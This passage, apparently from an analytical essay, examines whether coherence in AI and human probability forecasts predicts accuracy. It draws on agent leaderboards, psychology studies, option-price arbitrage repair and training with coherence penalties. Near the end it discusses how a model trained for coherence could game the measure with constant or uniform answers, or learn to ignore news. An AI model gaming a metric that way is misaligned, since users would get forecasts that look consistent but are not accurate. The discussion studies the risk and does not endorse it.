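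Points moved partly measures disagreement with the reviewer, so if the reviewer is a good forecaster, the measure could predict accuracy without detecting any inconsistency. When the reviewer cuts an agent's forecast of a ceasefire from 40% to 25%, the agent may have contradicted itself, or the reviewer may just be better informed about the war. In the second case, points moved measures the gap between the agent's forecast and a better forecaster's, which would be larger for weak agents.

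FutureSearch could separate these explanations by showing the reviewer each question without the agent's other forecasts. If the reviewer still moved the forecasts just as far, and those revisions predicted accuracy just as well, consistency would have little to do with the result. The published analysis includes no such control. The reviewer left most forecasts unchanged, so it wasn't rewriting everything it disagreed with, but this doesn't show why it changed the rest.

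Random error is a more favourable explanation. Independent errors with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points raise an agent's expected Brier score by 0.05², or 0.0025, which is nearly the 0.003 gap between second and fourth place on FutureSearch's leaderboard. Such errors also make related forecasts disagree, so a consistency measure would detect them without any outcome data. Consistency may therefore be a good way to rank agents that have similar views of the world but report them with different amounts of noise. It would not detect a mistake shared by all of an agent's forecasts.

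FutureSearch also reports that the points-moved measure distinguishes 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, while Brier scores distinguish only 22. Andrews and Sarkar report a larger difference, with arbitrage profit distinguishing 101 of 105 pairs of models and Brier scores 32. These results show that the coherence measures are precise, but not that they measure accuracy. The average length of the agents' answers might distinguish every pair without measuring accuracy.

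FutureSearch has a commercial interest in the result, since it sells forecasts and advertises the same kind of consistency review as a feature of its product. It does disclose the small number of agents and the concern about Claude Opus 5. It considers consistency the best signal available for questions too distant to grade, but the questions it tested resolved within weeks or months, and the result may not carry over to distant ones. An agent's errors about next month may be mostly noise, while its errors about 2036 may come mostly from a mistaken view of how the world is changing.

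### Evidence from people

Psychologists have studied the question for longer and with many more forecasters. Zhu and colleagues asked 268 people, from novices to poker experts, how often various three-card combinations would turn up in 1,000 deals. Each set of three questions covered every possibility, so the answers should have added up to 1,000. A second task asked the same questions about coloured balls in an urn. To avoid the problem with shared answers, the researchers compared coherence on one set of questions with accuracy on another. Of the 30 correlations for each group, 25 were significantly positive for novices, 16 for occasional players and 27 for experts, and none was significantly negative.

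People who were coherent about cards were more accurate about balls, and vice versa. Differences in recent poker experience did not explain the correlation. Zhu and colleagues suggest that some people imagine more examples before answering, because they have more mental capacity or try harder, and that this makes their answers both more coherent and more accurate. So the link among people may well have a common cause too. A tester can still use coherence to choose between forecasters, but making a forecaster more coherent would not necessarily give it the underlying ability.

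*Measuring probabilistic coherence to identify superior forecasters* (Ho, Budescu and Himmelstein, 2025) presents a questionnaire that tests how well people apply the rules of probability. In three forecasting tournaments, people who scored higher on it made more accurate forecasts, and this score predicted accuracy better than any other personal characteristic the researchers measured. The dominance theorem cannot explain this result, because the questionnaire was separate from the forecasts.

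Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016), in *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, surveyed economists about prostate cancer screening and found that those with consistent beliefs were no more accurate than the rest. Zhu and colleagues reply that the survey was unlikely to detect a link between coherence and accuracy. In their simulation of it, the two were correlated, but so weakly that the survey would have had only a 21% chance of finding the correlation. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, argue more broadly that there is little evidence that incoherence is harmful.

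Researchers have also used coherence to weight people's forecasts within a group. In *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013) adjusted people's answers to make them coherent and gave more weight to people whose answers needed less adjustment. This improved on a simple average by up to 30%. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* reports that weighting by credibility also significantly improved forecasts of the 2008 US presidential election, based on nearly half a million estimates from about 16,000 people.

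The 30% includes the benefits of both correcting the answers and weighting them. In *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, Collins, Mandel and colleagues (2023) separated the two by first making everyone's answers coherent, then comparing a weighted average with an unweighted one. They reanalysed data from 58 students who had judged statements on 60 topics, such as whether Neil Armstrong was the first person on the moon, whether Buzz Aldrin was, and whether either was. Weighting alone reduced the average error by up to 21.4%.

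Part of that reduction may have occurred because the error measure rewards confidence. Collins and colleagues measured error as the absolute difference between the answer and the truth, which is not a proper score. Someone who is 60% sure of a statement has an expected error of 0.48 if they say 60%, but only 0.40 if they say 100%. Heavy weighting often favoured people whose answers were both coherent and certain. This usually improved the average, because most of them were right, but made it much worse when they were wrong.

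In the reanalysis, weighting worked better when the students had judged related statements far apart than when they had judged them one after another. Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will answer coherently either way, but someone who is guessing will find it harder to stay coherent if they've forgotten their earlier answers. Similarly, an AI model's coherence across separate chats is probably a better sign of knowledge than its coherence within one conversation, where it can make its answers add up.

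Second, coherence on one topic poorly predicted accuracy on others. When Collins and colleagues weighted each student by their coherence on the other 59 topics, the improvement was small and unreliable, and it almost vanished when related statements had appeared together. If the same holds for language models, a model's coherent forecasts of share prices give little reason to trust its forecasts of wars.

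*Accuracy and Coherence* argues that a reasoner with limited resources may have to accept some risk of incoherence to be more accurate. For example, a research agent might learn more by reading different articles for each question, but its answers would then rest on different evidence and be less likely to be consistent with each other.

### A valid distribution with a bad tail

The clearest evidence that coherent forecasts can be badly wrong comes from forecasts of unusually high values. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) asked models about the future of simulated societies in the strategy game FreeCiv. Some questions were binary, such as whether the Romans would have more money at turn 180 than at turn 60. For matching questions, the models forecast the amount itself by giving its 10th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 90th percentiles.

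On the binary questions, more capable models had better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.45 between capability and accuracy. Merrill and colleagues scored the matching questions about amounts with the continuous ranked probability score, which adds up the Brier scores for every possible threshold. On these questions, the correlation was −0.42 for the most distant dates, so the more capable models did worse. The researchers then converted the quantiles for the quantities most prone to decline into forecasts for a single threshold. The more capable models did better again, with a correlation of 0.50, so the answer format did not cause the reversal.

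The problem was mostly in the 90th-percentile forecasts. More capable models recognised accelerating growth sooner and raised these forecasts to follow it, but the growth often stopped. The correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention, and +0.61 when growth was linear before a similar fall.

Two forecasts of next month's measles cases illustrate why coherence checks miss this. Both have a median of 500, but the first forecast's 90th percentile is 2,000 and the second's is 20,000. Each set of quantiles describes a valid distribution, and the threshold probabilities derived from it are in the right order. Both forecasts give a 50% chance of more than 500 cases, so they get the same Brier score on that question. The standard penalty for a 90th percentile above the outcome is a tenth of the difference. If there are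 600 cases, that penalty is 140 for the first forecast and 1,940 for the second.

Forecasts were sometimes far off even when the model's response mentioned the danger. When the prompt identified only the type of data, Claude Opus 4.6's response included the possibility that a currency reform would end Brazil's hyperinflation of the late 1980s. Its median forecasts still followed the trend and were about seven million times too high.

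The size of the effect is uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the −0.42 correlation runs from −0.72 to −0.02, and the models tested are older than the best current ones. Merrill and colleagues chose their housing, hyperinflation and COVID-19 data because a trend had broken, so those results can't show how often models fail this way in practice. Their measles data are more representative because they cover 1,339 outbreaks in US states and territories between 1928 and 1962, chosen without regard to how severe they became. In those data, forecasts 20 weeks ahead still showed a correlation of −0.41.

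## Whether repairing forecasts or training for coherence helps

Analysts often have to remove arbitrage from option prices before using them, because nearly all pricing models rule out arbitrage and so cannot reproduce prices that allow it. Smoothing fits a curve through all the prices, which changes almost every one. Filtering discards prices that look unreliable, such as those of options that seldom trade, along with any information in them. *Detecting and repairing arbitrage in traded option prices*, by Cohen, Reisinger and Wang, instead proposes repairing the data by changing as few prices as possible, since a single old quote that causes arbitrage is no reason to change the quotes around it.

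### Repairing option prices

Cohen and colleagues write the no-arbitrage conditions as *Ac* ≥ *b*, where *c* is the list of call prices, and *A* and *b* depend only on the strikes and dates. They then find the changes ε that

minimize Σⱼ |εⱼ| subject to *A*(*c* + ε) ≥ *b*.

This is a linear program. Finding the repair that changes the fewest prices is NP-hard in general, but minimizing the total absolute change usually leaves most prices alone. Minimizing squared changes does not, because several small changes then cost less than one large one. The calls at 14, 9 and 3, whose butterfly costs −1, show the difference:

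| | Strike 90 | Strike 100 | Strike 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prices | 14 | 9 | 3 |
| Smallest total absolute change | 14 | 8.5 | 3 |
| Smallest total squared change | 14.17 | 8.67 | 3.17 |

The program lowers the middle call's price because the butterfly contains two of those calls, so changing that price by 0.5 moves the butterfly's price as much as changing either outer call's price by 1. The adjustment is not evidence that the middle price was wrong.

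Dealers tend to quote a wide bid-ask spread when they are unsure of a price, so spreads provide some evidence of which prices are less reliable. Cohen and colleagues therefore penalize moving a price beyond its spread more than moving it within the spread. Suppose dealers quote 13.9 to 14.1 for the 90 call, 8.9 to 9.1 for the 100 call, and 1.5 to 4.5 for the 110 call. Their method would raise the 110 call to 4 and leave the others alone. It still allows prices to move outside their spreads because there may be no arbitrage-free prices inside all of them. For options on the Brazilian real on one day in September 2008, this version replaced four changes that went outside the spreads with six that stayed inside.

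Cohen and colleagues tried the method on currency options from 2007 to 2018, with 117 prices a day for each currency pair. On a typical day, almost none of the prices needed to change. Even with about 500 prices and 25,000 conditions, solving the program took 1.44 seconds on average.

Removing arbitrage does not restore the correct prices. In one test, Cohen and colleagues added large random errors to a quarter of a set of arbitrage-free prices and then repaired the set. Afterwards, 30.8% of the prices differed from the originals, so at least 5.8% of all the prices had been correct until the repair changed them.

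The repair still helped with the next step, estimating a model's parameters. Cohen and colleagues generated prices from a standard pricing model, added errors, and estimated the model's parameters from the result. Repairing the prices first made the estimates vary less from run to run. They also report that calibration error fell by more than 70% on average with small errors and more than 95% with large ones. But calibration error measures how well the model fits its input prices, and an arbitrage-free model will naturally fit arbitrage-free prices better.

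### Building the conditions into a model

Neural networks that predict option prices can predict prices that allow arbitrage even if their training data contain none. One remedy is to penalize violations during training. Zhang, Li and Zhang (2021) did this in *A Two-Step Framework for Arbitrage-Free Prediction of the Implied Volatility Surface*, using a network that predicts the next day's implied volatilities for S&P 500 options. An option's implied volatility is the volatility at which a standard formula gives its market price. They measured butterfly and calendar violations at about 1,600 combinations of strike and maturity and added the average violation to the network's prediction error.

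The penalties fell to zero on data the network had not seen, including the crash of 2020. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as only "almost free" of static arbitrage, because a violation could still occur between the points they checked. The network also predicted much better than a standard interpolation method, but the two methods differ in more than the penalties, so the comparison does not show that the penalties improved accuracy.

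The alternative is a model whose option prices satisfy every no-arbitrage condition whatever its parameters are. Buehler, Horvath and colleagues (2026) build one in *DYSANOS*. Its parameters can be any real numbers, and a fixed calculation turns them into positive volatilities. The model uses these volatilities to build a price distribution for each date, spreading out the previous date's distribution with random moves that average zero from every starting price. It then calculates option prices from the distributions.

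The guarantee does not cover accuracy. In the final version, about 81% of the model's prices fell within the market's bid-ask spreads, and Buehler and colleagues calculated this on the same 891 days of data they used to fit the model.

### Repairing forecasts

All of these methods have counterparts for forecasts. A tester could smooth a model's threshold probabilities by fitting a normal distribution to them, but this would change nearly every answer and impose a shape that may not match the model's forecast. The tester could also filter the answers by dropping one. If the model gives 70% for "above 90", 45% for "above 100" and 50% for "above 110", dropping either of the last two leaves a coherent pair, but the tester can't tell from the numbers which to drop.

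Forecasters who work with quantiles can easily repair answers in the wrong order by sorting them. Erdmann, Bentsen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks*, give the example of a car navigation system that predicts a likely journey time of 10 minutes and a worst case of 8. Sorting makes 8 minutes the likely time and 10 the worst case.

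Consider a model that gives a 40% chance that a share ends above 100 and a 50% chance that it ends above 110. Sorting swaps the two answers. Projection moves them to the nearest coherent pair, which is 45% for both if we measure distance by squared changes. The total Brier scores are:

| Share at maturity | Original: 40%, 50% | Projected: 45%, 45% | Sorted: 50%, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 or below | 0.410 | 0.405 | 0.410 |
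| Between 100 and 110 | 0.610 | 0.505 | 0.410 |
| Above 110 | 0.610 | 0.605 | 0.610 |

Projection improves the score in every case, as the dominance theorem requires. Sorting improves it only if the share price ends between 100 and 110, but then by nearly twice as much as projection does. On average, sorting does better if the chance of that outcome is above 5%. Projection assigns a probability of zero to that outcome, which is a strange forecast for a range that wide.

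Minimizing the total absolute change, as Cohen and colleagues do, does not give a unique repair here. Moving both forecasts to any common value from 40% to 50% makes the total change 10 points, but only values between about 44.8% and 45.3% improve the total Brier score whatever the outcome.

Bid-ask spreads help to choose between repairs of option prices, but forecasts usually come without them. A tester could instead ask each question many times and use the variation in the answers. If the standard deviation was 1 point for "above 100" and 3 points for "above 110", weighting each squared change by the inverse of the variance would move both forecasts to 41%. But a stable answer need not be accurate. GPT-OSS-120B nearly always repeated its answers about share returns exactly, including those that contradicted each other.

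Repairing all the answers together also matters. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns 50% to a question, 60% to a paraphrase, and 70% to a paraphrase of that paraphrase. If a program corrects each forecast by comparing it only with the forecast for the next paraphrase, the first two become about 55% and 65%, which still disagree.

### Asking for one distribution

A tester can avoid repairing forecasts by asking for a distribution and calculating every threshold probability from it. If a model gives 30% to "90 or below", 25% to "90 to 100", 15% to "100 to 110" and 30% to "above 110", the chance of ending above 100 is 15% + 30% = 45%. The chance of ending above a lower threshold can't be smaller than the chance for a higher one, because it is the same sum plus nonnegative amounts. If the four numbers total 110%, the tester can divide each by 1.1. Asking for a distribution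 is the forecasting equivalent of Buehler and colleagues' approach, and it is consistent with the finding that GPT-OSS-120B was almost perfectly coherent when it saw all its questions at once.

The guarantee covers only answers that come from the same distribution. If another user asks about "above 105" in a new chat, the model may use a different distribution. A forecasting service could save the distribution and calculate later answers from it, but it would have to decide when news justified a new one. Questions that combine several quantities would need a joint distribution, which quickly becomes too large to ask for as quantities are added.

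Requiring coherence need not reduce accuracy. Erdmann and colleagues built a network whose quantiles cannot cross, using lookup tables whose entries must stay in order. It did at least as well as an unconstrained network on hourly forecasts of sunlight up to 36 hours ahead. They prefer this to sorting the quantiles, which can also improve accuracy but discards the relationships between quantiles that the network learned.

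### Scores before and after repair

FutureSearch calculated Brier scores for its nine agents before and after the reviewing model revised their forecasts. All nine improved, four of them significantly:

| Agent | Improvement in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.0031 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0027 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.0026 |
| GPT-5.5 in its developer's agent software | 0.0017 |

The other improvements ranged from 0.0003 for Claude Opus 5 to 0.0014. On just the forecasts the reviewer changed, the average improvement across agents was 0.0048.

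The results for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are unlikely to be due to chance, with p-values below 0.001 for both. But the nine results are not independent, since every agent answered the same questions and had its forecasts revised in the same way. The agents whose forecasts changed most also tended to improve most, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. FutureSearch takes this to mean that inconsistent agents have more to gain from repair. It could also mean that the reviewer was a better forecaster than the agents.

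The improvement came from a reviewer's judgement about which forecasts looked implausible together, and is not evidence that repairing violations of the no-arbitrage conditions helps. FutureSearch says its agents rarely violate these conditions, so a purely logical repair would have left most of these forecasts unchanged.

In 2024, Paleka and colleagues tried a purely logical repair with GPT-4o-mini. Their program generated questions related to the original one, asked the model all of them, and found the coherent answers that a trader would use to make the largest sure profit. It then returned the corrected answer to the original question. Repeating the procedure up to four times made the model's answers steadily more consistent with the rules the program used, most of all negation. But the answers did not reliably become more consistent with other rules, or more accurate.

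The lack of improvement in accuracy is consistent with the dominance theorem, which guarantees a better total score for the whole group of answers. The program kept only one answer from each group, and that answer's score can get worse. If a model gives 70% to a question and 40% to a paraphrase, changing the 70% to 55.5% worsens its score whenever the event occurs. On average, combining two answers should still help if their errors are independent. But if the model has misjudged the situation, both answers are likely to share the mistake, and combining them won't remove it.

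### Training on outcomes alone

Forecasts can also become more coherent without anyone aiming for it. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* describes OpenForecaster-8B, a version of Qwen3-8B that its developers trained on about 52,000 questions from news articles, such as who would become a country's next prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The training rewarded the model for correct answers and for accurate probabilities, and never compared its answers to related questions. The developers then ran the checks that Paleka and colleagues had published for events up to 2028:

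| Rule | Arbitrage metric before | Arbitrage metric after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
| All ten rules | 0.031 | 0.026 | −15% |

The frequentist metric fell by only 4% overall. The paper's main text gives improvements of 44% and 19%, which do not match these detailed results.

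The large improvement on the consequence rule is encouraging for threshold and deadline questions. But that rule may have improved while the negation rule got worse for reasons that have little to do with better reasoning. Most specific guesses on open-ended questions are wrong, so a model trained on them learns to give low probabilities. Suppose this habit carries over to yes-or-no questions and multiplies every probability by 0.8. Threshold answers of 70%, 45% and 30% become 56%, 36% and 24%, which are still in the right order. But answers of 70% and 30% to a question and its negation become 56% and 24%, which add up to 80% instead of 100%. The published results don't show whether this happened, but they do show that improvement on one rule is weak evidence of improvement on another.

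### Rewarding coherence directly

Andrews proposes adding the arbitrage profit to a model's training objective as a penalty. For the answers of 40% and 50% above, the profit is half the difference between them, or 0.05. Raising the 40% by a point reduces the profit as much as lowering the 50% by a point. If training could adjust the two answers separately, it would move them toward each other at the same rate until they met at 45%, whatever the right answers were.

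Andrews acknowledges this limit, describing the penalty's role as "measurement and regularization, not a standalone objective". Regularization means adding a term to the main training goal to discourage certain kinds of solution. Here the main goal could be a good Brier score on questions with known outcomes. The true probabilities are coherent, so their penalty is zero. Adding the penalty therefore does not change which forecast is best, and can only affect which imperfect forecasts the training favours.

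Combining the coherence penalty with a reward for accuracy could be most useful for distant questions, which have no outcomes to train on. Suppose training on outcomes raises a model's forecast that some event will happen by the end of 2027 from 10% to 20%, while its forecast for the end of 2036 stays at 15%. The two forecasts then break the deadline rule. The penalty pushes the 2027 forecast down and the 2036 forecast up, but the reward for accuracy works against lowering the 2027 forecast, so most of the change should fall on the 2036 one. Outcomes from 2027 would then have changed the model's forecast for 2036.

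Paleka and colleagues warn that a model trained for coherence could learn to do well on a consistency measure without becoming more accurate. For example, a constant answer of 50% would pass several of their rules. Andrews's full test is harder to pass this way, because answering 50% for each of four possible ranges of a share's return would total 200%. But a model could still pass without looking at any data by answering 25% for every range of every share and adding these up correctly for larger ranges. A model with a uniform bias can also pass, for example if its forecast of every share's year-end price is 10% too high.

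How strongly training pushes a model toward such answers depends on the weight of the penalty. The forecaster in the earlier example who gave 90% to rain and 15% to dry weather has an arbitrage profit of 0.025, but its total Brier score is on average about 0.32 better than the score of the coherent forecaster who always answers 50%. The penalty would need a weight of about 13 before the second forecaster scored better overall. A modest weight seems fairly safe in this case, although it would push a much less coherent model harder toward such answers.

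A subtler danger is that the model learns to ignore evidence. In Andrews and Sarkar's tests, a news headline made GPT-OSS-120B's forecasts much less coherent. Training could reduce this incoherence by teaching the model either to judge the news consistently across questions or to disregard headlines. Disregarding headlines is easier to learn and would reduce the incoherence penalty just as well.

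Andrews reports no training run with the full Dutch book penalty, but lists several experiments with related goals. Kim and colleagues had found drift in repeated answers, and they reduced it by training on a measure of self-consistency. In 2025, Lee and colleagues proposed adding rewards for consistency when training forecasters. In work from 2026, Qiu and colleagues trained models to imitate a program that follows Bayes' rule, and the improvement carried over to new tasks. Dragonevskiy comes closest to the full idea and trained small models against traders with limited abilities. These experiments show that training can make models more coherent, but there seems to be no published comparison of how well a current model forecasts real events with and without the full penalty.

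### What a fair test would measure

To test whether training for coherence improves forecasts, one could train two copies of a model on the same questions with known outcomes and penalize only one copy for violating the no-arbitrage conditions. Calculating the penalty requires the model to answer many extra questions, so the other copy should get an equal amount of extra training on outcomes. Otherwise, any improvement might come from the additional computing.

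The main result should be the Brier score on new questions, preferably on subjects that the penalty did not cover. The researchers should also check whether each copy is coherent on kinds of questions that they left out of the training, and whether it still responds to evidence. To test the response to evidence, they could show both copies real headlines and measure how much each copy's score improves when it revises its forecasts. If the penalized copy had learned to ignore the news, it would revise its forecasts only slightly and its score would improve little.

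If a program asks two questions to correct one answer, a test of repair should compare the corrected answer with the average of two answers to the original question. That would separate the benefit of finding a contradiction from the benefit of averaging out noise.

The effects may be small, so these tests would need many questions. FutureSearch's 1,430 questions were enough to detect improvements of about 0.0026 for some agents, and detecting half that improvement would take about four times as many. The questions would also have to resolve within months for the tests to finish soon, and a penalty that improved these short-term forecasts might not improve forecasts for 2036.
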